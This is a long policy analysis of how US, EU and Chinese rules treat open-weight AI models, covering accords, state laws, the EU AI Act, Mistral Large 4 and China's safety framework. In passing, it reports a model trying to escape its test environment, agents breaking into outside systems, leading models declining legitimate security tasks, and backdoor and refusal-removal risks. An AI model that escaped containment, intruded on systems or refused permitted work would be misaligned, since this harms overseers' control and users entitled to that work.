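On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. In the first, internal layer, each company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and after deployment, and prevents them from hacking or otherwise entering systems without authorization.

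The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will set up internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

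These milestones do not distinguish open models from closed ones. Because the companies make the commitments, the accord covers developers that the federal review reportedly exempts, such as Meta and Nvidia, which both signed it and publish weights. An auditor could check how Meta tests an open model before release. But monitoring during deployment can cover only the copies that Meta or a cooperating host runs, so the accord's controls are weakest for copies run elsewhere, where open-weight misuse is most likely. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance.

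### State laws that cover open developers

States have gone further than the federal government by imposing binding duties. The administration's Action Plan calls for keeping federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, but also for not interfering with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not exempt open-weight models, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights.

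The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition may therefore exclude some serious cyber misuse, such as an intrusion in which a criminal directs the model through each step.

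SB 53 also uses a version of marginal risk. A developer does not have to count information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline therefore includes books and websites but not earlier AI models. This partly avoids the problem of a moving baseline, because a developer cannot dismiss a dangerous answer by pointing out that an earlier open model also gave it.

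An open developer can meet some of the law's duties more easily than others:

| Duty under SB 53 | When it applies | What publishing the weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | Before release, with updates | Nothing prevents compliance |
| Developers publish a transparency report on a new model | At or before release | Nothing prevents compliance |
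| Large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights | Until release | The published weights no longer need protection from theft |
| Developers report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovery | After release | The developer may never discover an incident on a private machine |

Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, but the law does not set a level of danger above which they must withhold a model's weights. A company could disclose that its model poses a serious risk and still release the weights if its own framework allowed it.

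The compute threshold leaves out many open models. Beam, which the American start-up Reflection AI released in October 2026, uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. If Reflection had trained Beam on a hypothetical 30 trillion tokens, the estimate would be:

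6 × 23 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about one twenty-fourth of California's threshold. Later stages of training would add to the total, but they would need more than 20 times the compute of the first stage to reach the threshold. The threshold spares smaller developers paperwork, but a model below it can still have a dangerous speciality.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and also has no exemption for open weights. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, less time than California allows. The shorter deadline makes little difference when the developer of an open-weight model does not know an incident has happened.

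### Limits on Chinese models

The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, newsletter article, 15 October 2026) describes two proposals that would limit the government's own use of them, neither of which had become law by then.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the first, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), on 1 October. It would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models. An American company that built a product on Qwen could then lose its federal customers. The bill would allow limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

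The second is section 1651 of the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, which applies to the Department of Defense. It names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and covers models substantially derived from theirs. Fine-tuning one of these models, merging it with another or training a new model on its outputs would not remove the restriction. This could be difficult to enforce because a model's weights do not come with a reliable record of which models it was derived from.

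These limits address risks to the government as a user. A Chinese model might contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that an outsider can trigger, or slant its answers towards Beijing's positions. The Action Plan directs CAISI to look for both. These are reasonable concerns when an agency chooses software, but removing DeepSeek from Pentagon computers does not stop a criminal from downloading it.

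Officials' other complaints are about how Chinese companies build their models. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. The newsletter also describes allegations of large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's outputs. By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over those allegations.

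### Danger or nationality

Suppose a closed American model, an open American model and an open Chinese model are equally good at hacking. The table shows how each measure would treat the two open models.

| Measure | What decides whether it applies | Open American model | Open Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal frontier review, as reported | Cyber capability, closed weights and an American developer | Exempt | Outside the review |
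| CAISI testing | A developer's agreement before release; public weights need none | Possible | Possible after release |
| White House accord | The company's signature | Covers Meta and Nvidia | No Chinese signatory |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, with heavier duties above a revenue threshold | No exemption | No exemption by nationality |
| Proposed procurement limits | The model's origin | Unaffected unless derived from a listed Chinese model | Barred from the federal uses covered |

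Only the closed American model would go to the NSA for review. The two open models have the same hacking ability, so the proposed procurement limits would distinguish them only by origin. Among closed American models, the review does distinguish by danger, selecting the most capable. No federal measure treats a dangerous open model differently from a harmless one.

This arrangement is partly defensible, because Moonshot would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review and the risk of a backdoor does depend on who built the model. But the government does not need Moonshot's permission to test weights that anyone can download. It could publish warnings about the most dangerous open models, whatever their origin, and ask hosts and defenders to prepare. The warnings would not prevent a release, but they would direct attention to the models most likely to cause harm.

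*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute think tank, proposes an antitrust safe harbour that would let AI companies cooperate on security threats and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute acknowledges that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they must be good enough to compete with Chinese models and still be safe to publish. Companies that declined the safe harbour could continue to release models without an evaluation.

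## The EU exemption for open-source models and its removal at systemic risk

The reported American review of frontier models excludes open-weight models, however dangerous they are. By contrast, the EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork. They lose this exemption once a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and from that point developers of open and closed models have the same duties. These rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

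### What the exemption removes

Article 53(1) gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities
- give information about the model to companies that build products on it
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

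Article 53(2) exempts providers from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, usage, modification and distribution. They must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Under Article 54(6), the same conditions exempt providers based outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it before they offer a model there.

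Open-source providers must still meet the two copyright-related duties because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. Like all other providers, they must also cooperate with the authorities.

The exemption does not remove any safeguards against misuse. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer of an equally capable closed model would have to provide more documentation, but would not have to test the model for help with weapons or hacking either. The exemption matters for misuse only indirectly. The AI Office can learn from documentation what a developer found in its own tests, and without it the office may be slower to notice a dangerous model. However, the office can download an open model and test it without asking anyone.

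### Which licences count as open-source

The Commission explained the conditions in guidelines of July 2025. These do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act. A licence fails the test if it does any of the following:

- limits use to research or non-commercial purposes
- forbids redistribution
- restricts use once a company passes a certain number of users
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses

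A developer may still require users to credit it and to redistribute the model under comparable terms. The guidelines also accept narrow safety clauses against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the clauses are proportionate and do not discriminate. A licence can therefore forbid weapons development and still count as free and open-source. Such a clause gives the developer legal grounds to ask a hosting site to remove a version built for misuse.

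To keep the exemption, the developer must not make money from access to the model. Charging for access, tying it to a paid support contract or demanding personal data in return normally ends the exemption. The developer can sell optional services if people can use the model fully without them. Putting the weights on a public repository does not count as monetisation.

The public information on usage must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what users need to integrate it technically. The developer doesn't have to publish a safety evaluation, so someone who downloads an exempt model may not learn whether anyone has tested it for dangerous biological knowledge.

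### The threshold, and who can move a model across it

Article 51, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, sets out two ways for a model to enter the systemic-risk category. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

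The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it decides, by itself or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the size of the model and its training data, its performance on benchmarks, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market. That measure suits closed models better than open ones, because someone who runs a private copy doesn't register with the developer.

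A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as a systemic-risk model. Publishing the weights is not enough to avoid the rules, since under the Act's explanatory *Recital 104*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, transparency and an open-source licence do not by themselves exempt a systemic-risk model.

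Recital 112 explains why the notice should come early. Developers reserve computing power well before a large training run, so they usually know in advance that a model will pass the threshold. The recital calls early notice especially important for models that developers plan to release as open-source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterward.

No provision requires a developer to wait for the AI Office's approval before publishing weights, so the office has to use the time between notice and publication to ask questions and, if necessary, press for changes.

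Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models classified as having systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. Recital 110 names lower barriers to CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks. The Commission repeated both when enforcement began, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

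### Three models under the same law

Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training takes:

6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the EU threshold. It is also well above 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the guidelines treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer could publish this model under a free licence or a non-commercial one. A second developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and publishes it under a free licence.

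| Duty | Smaller model, free licence | Smaller model, non-commercial licence | Larger model, free licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Exempt | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
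| Cooperation with authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification of the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A free licence reduces the smaller model's paperwork but does not change its misuse duties. The larger model has the full set of duties even under a free licence, so a developer above the threshold gains nothing under these articles by choosing one.

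Even if the smaller model gives real help with a biological weapon, its developer has no duty under Article 55 to look for the problem unless the model's overall capabilities match those of the most advanced models or the Commission designates it. Until then, the free-licence version also keeps its exemption. If the Commission designated the model after release, all the duties in the right-hand column would apply, but people would already have copies, so the developer would have to reduce a risk it no longer controls.

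The Act's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, which leaves a further gap for very specialised ones. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the rules, regardless of its training compute or how useful it might be to someone working on a toxin.

### What the Code of Practice asks of an open release

Article 55 is brief, so developers look for detail in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies only to systemic-risk models. Signatories must assess four risks in every such model, including CBRN attacks and cyber offence. For both, the danger is that the model could significantly lower barriers for malicious actors or increase the harm they could do.

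The assessment must consider how the developer will distribute the model and how easily others could remove its safeguards. Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could. For a closed model, this mostly means using clever prompts and giving the model access to tools, but for an open-weight model it must also include fine-tuning. On a fair reading of the Code, testing the model only as released would not be enough.

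Signatories then compare the risk with their own acceptance criteria, which they set in advance and the AI Office can challenge. The criteria must be measurable, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, and signatories must leave a safety margin for errors and later improvements to the model. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

The most demanding requirement for open models is that their safeguards be robust enough under adversarial pressure, which Samwald and colleagues illustrate with fine-tuning attacks. Their list of possible safeguards includes data filtering, refusal training, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and staged access, which may mean holding back the weights at first. A developer cannot monitor copies that others run privately. If it also has no built-in safeguard that withstands fine-tuning, it can comply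 only by showing that the model would be acceptably safe with every refusal removed, or by keeping the weights private. So the Code does not ban open release, but it can require a developer to withhold the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model.

After release, signatories must keep watching for misuse. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods that don't depend on hosting, such as collecting user reports and searching public forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of the model. These would catch a popular modified version on a public site, but probably not a small group working offline. Incidents must be reported quickly, within two days for some that affect critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But a developer may never learn of an incident on a private machine, as is also true under the American state laws.

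The reporting deadline is another weakness. Signatories prepare a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release, but they don't have to give it to the AI Office until the model reaches the market, and can sometimes send the full version a little later. This is tolerable for a hosted model because the office can still demand corrections after release. With open weights, the office might first read the full report on the day the files become public. Signatories planning an open release should send the report much earlier, and the Commission could reasonably ask them to.

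### Security duties and marginal risk

The Code's security commitment covers theft, leaks and unauthorised access. It no longer applies to a model once the developer makes the weights available for download. It also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model already available for download.

This exemption applies the concept of marginal risk in the European rules. A thief who steals a closed model gains little if a better one is available for free, so guarding the closed model would do little for public safety. As in American guidance, the baseline for comparison changes as better open models are released. Suppose a closed model scores 55 on a measure of dangerous capability and the best downloadable model scores 50. The closed model's developer must protect its weights. If another company then publishes a model that scores 60, that duty ends, although the closed model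 is as dangerous as before.

"Inferior" is hard to apply because models often have uneven strengths. A closed model could be weaker overall than the best open one but better at designing pathogens. The sensible reading is that a developer can relax security only if its model is inferior in each of the dangerous capabilities.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* doesn't extend this exemption to the decision to publish. It separately lets signatories avoid some work, such as outside evaluation, if their model is "similarly safe" to a reference model that has already been shown to comply with the Code. A dangerous model would not qualify as a reference model just because it is public. NTIA's approach in the United States was more permissive, because it did not count risks that already-released weights made possible.

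The European approach prevents developers from using one small increase in risk to justify the next. However, a signatory might have to withhold a model that is no more dangerous than a Chinese one already on Hugging Face. Withholding it would do little to protect anyone, and European users would turn to the Chinese model.

The European Commission's list of signatories includes several companies that publish weights, among them Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Google and OpenAI. It also includes xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Developers that haven't signed must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

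### Mistral Large 4 as a test

Mistral Large 4 is the most important European test of these rules so far. Mistral published the weights on 29 October 2026, two days later than announced. During the preview, it monitored the public API and automatically blocked malicious requests, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Security companies and state authorities could use a less restricted version through a private API, which was a useful precaution because it came closer to testing what an attacker would use. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that the model tried to go beyond its test environment. Mistral said it had expected this and was able to prevent it.

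Mistral kept training the model during this period. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the three extra weeks improved the model's coding and cyber-defence scores. The published model was therefore more capable than the preview, though perhaps only slightly. The preview scored 50 on an index of cyber skills from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and Mistral gives 51 for the final version. Still, a developer that cannot withdraw a model should repeat the most important misuse tests on the exact version it will publish.

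Mistral AI's flagship model, Large 4, is free to download but does not appear to qualify for the open-source exemption, whatever its capabilities. It requires hosting services to obtain a separate commercial licence, a condition the guidelines rule out for exempt models. Mistral AI released the model's predecessor, Large 3, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Whether Large 4 counts as a systemic-risk model is less clear. Mistral's documents do not state its classification, news.at reports. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so the answer should eventually be public. In the meantime, the hardware allows a rough estimate. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* gives 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* gives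 a training time of two months, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a number format common in training. Running at full speed throughout, the chips would have performed:

3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Real training runs waste much of this capacity. At 35 per cent of full speed, the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. The total would fall below the threshold only if Mistral used less than about 20 per cent of the chips' capacity. That is possible, particularly since models like Large 4, which activate only some of their parameters at a time, are harder to train efficiently. Large 4 is more likely than not above the EU threshold, and probably well below California's.

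If the model exceeded the threshold, Mistral could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that Large 4 trails the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lends this some support, reporting that at least five Chinese open models scored higher on Artificial Analysis's general index. But the preview also scored 82 per cent on a test of reproducing and patching software vulnerabilities, the highest score in the comparison. This does not show that Large 4 is more capable than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored almost nothing, apparently because they declined tasks. The score still makes it harder to argue that Large 4 poses no serious cyber risk.

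The same comparison shows a problem with using compute as a measure of danger. The last column below gives the amount of training data each model would have needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated with the six-operations rule.

| Model | Active parameters | Cyber index score | Tokens needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 49 billion | 50 | 34 trillion |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 56 | 40 trillion |
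| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 50 | 93 trillion |

For comparison, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Large 4 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro could plausibly be on either side of the threshold. GLM-5.3-Flash is probably below it, unless later training or the production of synthetic data used much more compute, but it has the same cyber score as the Large 4 preview. Mistral could therefore have to assess the risk of attacks, while Z.ai would have no such duty for a model with the same measured cyber ability unless the Commission designated that model.

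A lower threshold would catch more models like GLM-5.3-Flash, but also many harmless ones. Designation is the better remedy because the Commission can base it on tests of what a model can do. The AI Office could run standard cyber and biological tests on each prominent open model as soon as it is released. The model would already be public, but the Office could still warn defenders and require the developer to assess its next model properly.

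### Open models in Europe's sovereignty strategy

The EU has reasons to want capable open models. Recital 102 of the AI Act credits open-source software and data with supporting research, innovation and economic growth. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European technology, especially open-source AI. The EU also helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models for European languages.

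These policies stem from a wish to depend less on foreign technology companies. The provider or the US government can cut off a company that uses an American model through an API. This happened to some extent in June 2026, when the United States temporarily restricted distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). European governments and businesses that hold a model's weights can keep running it on their own computers despite such restrictions.

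Cybersecurity strengthens the argument. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, told Journal du Net that some customers cannot use closed models for defence because their access is limited or unavailable. Mistral sells a competing product, but the complaint is plausible because the leading American models declined many tasks in the vulnerability test. A defender with its own copy of Large 4 decides which security tasks to use it for.

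Mistral warns that organisations running their own copies of its model have to install their own protections, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*. An attacker with a copy can therefore choose to run it without them. Once the model is out, it is "impossible to contain access", Mistral's Pierre Stock said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He presented this as protection against being cut off, and CNA adds that it also means anyone can use the model.

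European policymakers therefore value open weights for a property that also weakens the AI Act's strongest enforcement tools. The conflict is small for most models, because a model with little dangerous capability can be both open and lightly regulated. It becomes serious for models near the frontier, which Europe most needs if it is to rely less on American services. If the Commission enforced the Code strictly, it might well hold back Mistral first, because Mistral has signed the Code and is the leading European developer of large open models.

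The exemption is too weak an incentive to resolve this. A free licence spares a developer some documentation, and only if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. Mistral evidently valued the right to charge other hosting companies for Large 4 more than that. If the EU wants its developers to publish strong models under free licences, offering them computing power and public contracts would probably influence them more than the exemption does.

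### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

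The Commission has not named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty and security, reportedly confirmed that the safety requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Open-model developers could have received either kind of request. They are especially exposed to requests about training data, because even exempt models must have a published summary of the data used to train them. Those requests protect copyright holders but do not address weapons or hacking.

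If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a systemic-risk model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They include Mistral Large 2, which the community guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) places above the compute threshold.

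On 11 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls recall the Act's most severe measure and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall could be effective against a closed model because the developer can switch off the service in the EU.

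The Commission could order the developer of an open-weight model to delete the files from its own pages and stop offering the model through an API. Hosting sites might also remove their copies. This would make the model harder for casual users to find, and the prospect of a fine might make developers more careful before publishing. But copies people had already downloaded would stay in use.

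## China's promotion of open models and the risks its framework names

Chinese companies publish many of the open-weight models that American and European regulators have to take into account, and the Chinese government encourages these releases. Chinese authorities have also issued a safety framework that lists weapons, cyberattacks and criminal use of open models among the risks of AI. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the largest Chinese models. Neither the framework nor the proposal is known to have stopped a release.

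### Beijing's reasons for open source

The Chinese government values open models largely because they help AI spread. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on the AI Plus initiative. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, describes the initiative's aim as bringing AI into use throughout society so that innovation and wider use reinforce each other. The opinions also support open-source communities and encourage universities to give students credit for open-source contributions. In July 2025, China had proposed cross-border open-source communities in its Global AI Governance Action Plan to make AI easier to develop and use.

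In *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), Gu Yekai of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, gives the practical reasons for promoting open models. Gu writes that an open model saves companies the cost of training one from scratch and, as the White House also argues, suits organisations with sensitive data. Gu adds that open models give developing countries advanced capabilities at low cost, and that developers can still earn money from hosting, agent platforms and fine-tuning.

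China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. Chinese models also processed 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, and led the world for the 29th week in a row. These figures show wide use, but the download count includes repeat and automated downloads, and the OpenRouter total may include closed Chinese models.

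Open source also serves self-reliance. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. The framework lists foreign export restrictions and technology barriers as a danger to the AI supply chain. Its remedies include releasing AI technology under open-source terms and jointly developing chips, frameworks and software. Open source is therefore a safety measure in this document, meant to protect against losing access to foreign technology. Gu reports progress on the chips, noting that in June 2026 Meituan, a delivery company, released a trillion-parameter model that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese hardware.

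The third benefit is influence abroad. Gu's example is Sea-Lion v4, a model for South-East Asian languages that developers in Singapore built on Alibaba's Qwen. Developers who build on a Chinese model have some reason to stay with its successors. The American Action Plan wants American models to set standards in this way. Gu does not discuss misuse.

### The dangers in the first framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024. The committee writes that AI can lower the threshold for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, generating malicious code and writing phishing emails. It adds that AI can greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The wording on weapons is very close to that of the 2023 US executive order, except that the committee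 added missiles and left out radiological weapons.

Version 1.0 of the framework has no separate entry for misuse of open models. The closest entry is the risk that models adapted from a foundation model will inherit its security flaws. That entry concerns accidents and poor security, and does not cover someone deliberately training away a model's refusals.

A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk to countermeasures. For cyberattacks, it lists protecting the model from interference and tampering while it runs. That would help a company whose model is under attack but would do little about an attacker who uses a model as a tool. The measures for weapons are better suited to the danger. Providers should limit a service to its intended uses, remove features that people might abuse, and improve their ability to trace end use to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction.

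Of these measures, only removing features can work for open weights, and fine-tuning can undo it. The committee's guidelines for developers and service providers are also written as if a company still controls the model. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to roll a commercial model back to an earlier version, and providers should reserve the right to end a service when they detect misuse.

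The committee asks developers, service providers and users in general to take the technical measures, without assigning each measure to one of them. Separate guidelines divide some of the work, asking developers to test their models regularly and write detailed reports, and service providers to monitor risks and report incidents to the authorities. But nobody is responsible for monitoring misuse of a model that its developer published and no company hosts.

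### What changed in 2025

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. By then, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had made open-weight models much more prominent. According to China Daily's summary of the preface, AI had advanced "beyond expectation", partly because developers had open-sourced efficient, lightweight models that made AI much easier to deploy.

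In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace consider the framework's new version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They identify two such risks in it: defects in an open model can spread and grow as others fine-tune and deploy it, and open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" The first risk expands on the 2024 entry on inherited flaws. The second is new, and developers cannot prevent such training once they have published the weights.

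The drafters also expanded the discussion of weapons. They warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Extremists and terrorists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model with the user's question.

| Risk | Framework | Countermeasure | Effect once the weights are public |
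|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes cyberattacks easier | 1.0 | Protect the running model from interference and tampering | Does not hinder an attacker with a copy |
| Non-experts get help with weapons | 1.0 | Limit services, remove features open to abuse, trace end use | Nobody can trace a private copy |
| Defects spread from open models | 2.0 | Strengthen assessment of how flaws spread | Anyone with the weights can do the assessment |
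| Criminals train malicious models | 2.0 | The same assessment | May reveal how easy this is, but does not prevent it |
| Extremists obtain weapons knowledge | 2.0 | Exclude sensitive data from training | A user can supply the data later |

Sheehan and Singer call the response to open-source risks unsatisfying, with good reason. The drafters recommend more assessment but attach no consequence to a bad result. The response to weapons knowledge is more concrete, but it was already in version 1.0 in nearly the same words, and it is poorly suited to the danger that the drafters added. Keeping a document on nerve agents out of the training data makes little difference if the system retrieves that document while answering a question. Excluding the data still has some value, since a model with little training in chemistry would be less able to use the document.

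Version 2.0 also introduces five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the three factors that determine the level: where people apply the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The factors do not include whether the weights are public, although this affects all the safeguards. Where and how widely people use a model are also hard to judge when they run copies privately.

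Version 1.0 of the framework sorted its guidelines by who should follow them, while version 2.0 sorts them by stage in a system's life. The new arrangement makes it easier to check that every stage is covered. But responsibility for an open model passes from the developer to others when the developer publishes the weights, and guidance organised by stage can leave that handover unclear.

### The framework's legal standing

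The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law, and neither version can require a test before weights are published. Both versions do make proposals for later rules. Version 1.0 recommends regular testing and proposes that the authorities register AI systems above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. Version 2.0 calls for an AI safety assessment system.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such proposals into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They have some evidence for this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by autumn 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's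 main internet and AI regulator, guided the project, and Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors.

But labelling serves the party's interest in controlling information, so the speed of that standard is weak evidence of how soon one on weapons or open weights might follow. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 of the framework, and note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November, applies to services, so its duties fall on companies that deploy a model.

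### The proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, divides the AI entries into 6 bans and 17 restrictions. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain free to export.

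The announcement's additions to the catalogue are a draft, on which the ministries took comments until 15 November. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. The duty also covers exports that companies had begun but not finished. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty.

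For open weights, the most important entry is the restriction on the core technology of large models. This covers the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. The entry applies if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
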